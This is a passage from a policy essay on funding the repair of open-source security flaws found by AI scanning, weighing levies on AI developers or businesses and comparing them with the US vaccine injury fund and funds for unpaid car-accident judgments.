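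The company that generates a report should pay for checking it, unless the maintainer has agreed to pay. The company controls how many reports it sends, and it will send too many if it doesn't pay for the false ones. Charging it for the repair as well would discourage it from reporting real flaws.

### A levy for open-source repairs

If the finder shouldn't pay for the repair, the companies that use the software are the natural candidates. A few already pay voluntarily. In *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*, Miricioiu (2026) reports that the software company Sentry raised its yearly open-source budget from $750,000 to $1 million. Twenty-five donors giving $1 million each could cover the higher estimate of $25 million. But companies that give nothing get the same repaired code, so voluntary giving will probably remain too low.

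A compulsory levy could fall on AI developers or on commercial users of software. Suppose it has to raise $25 million a year.

| Levy | Rate needed, on invented figures | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All revenue from AI services, $100 billion | 0.025% | Developers of free open-weight models pay little |
| Revenue from AI security work only, $500 million | 5% | Falls mostly on defenders |
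| 50,000 large and medium-sized businesses | $500 each on average | Some use much more open-source code than others |

The objection that a levy burdens defenders applies strongly to the second version. A vendor that spends $100,000 on AI scanning would pay $5,000 more, while a thief using a downloaded model would pay nothing. Under the first version, the same vendor would pay only $25 more, which is too little to discourage anyone from scanning.

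A levy on AI developers is harder to apply to open-weight models. A company that gives its model away may have no revenue to tax, even if attackers prefer that model. The levy would still raise the money, but companies that charge for their models would be paying for repairs that free models had also made urgent.

The levy on businesses avoids this problem, because a business benefits from repaired code whichever model an attacker might have used. The levy could vary with turnover. Basing it on how much open-source code each company runs would be fairer, but measuring that might cost more than $500. Companies that already pay maintainers, as Sentry does, should be able to deduct those payments.

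Money won't produce repairs immediately. At Mozilla, which has paid staff, more than 100 people contributed code to April's security fixes, according to *Mythos found the bugs. Who funds the fixes?* A project with one volunteer can't quickly put a large grant to use. The fund should hire engineers who can work on many projects, and pay maintainers for their time. Paying per patch would reward trivial or hasty repairs.

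The US vaccine injury program is a useful comparison because it shows that a small charge on a widely used product can support a large fund. Congress created this no-fault fund in 1986 and finances it with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. People with recognized injuries can receive compensation without proving that a manufacturer was careless.

A similar fund for breach victims would be much more expensive than one for repairs. Serious vaccine injuries are rare, but a single breach can affect half the country. Paying just $100 to each of Equifax's 147 million victims would have cost $14.7 billion, almost 600 times the yearly repair levy. A victims' fund could cover only documented losses, or only court judgments that a bankrupt company can't pay. Shavell describes funds that cover such unpaid judgments for car accidents, including one in New Jersey financed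 by car insurers. If vendors paid into a victims' fund at a flat rate, careful vendors would subsidize careless ones, so the rate should rise for vendors whose known classes of flaw keep causing claims.
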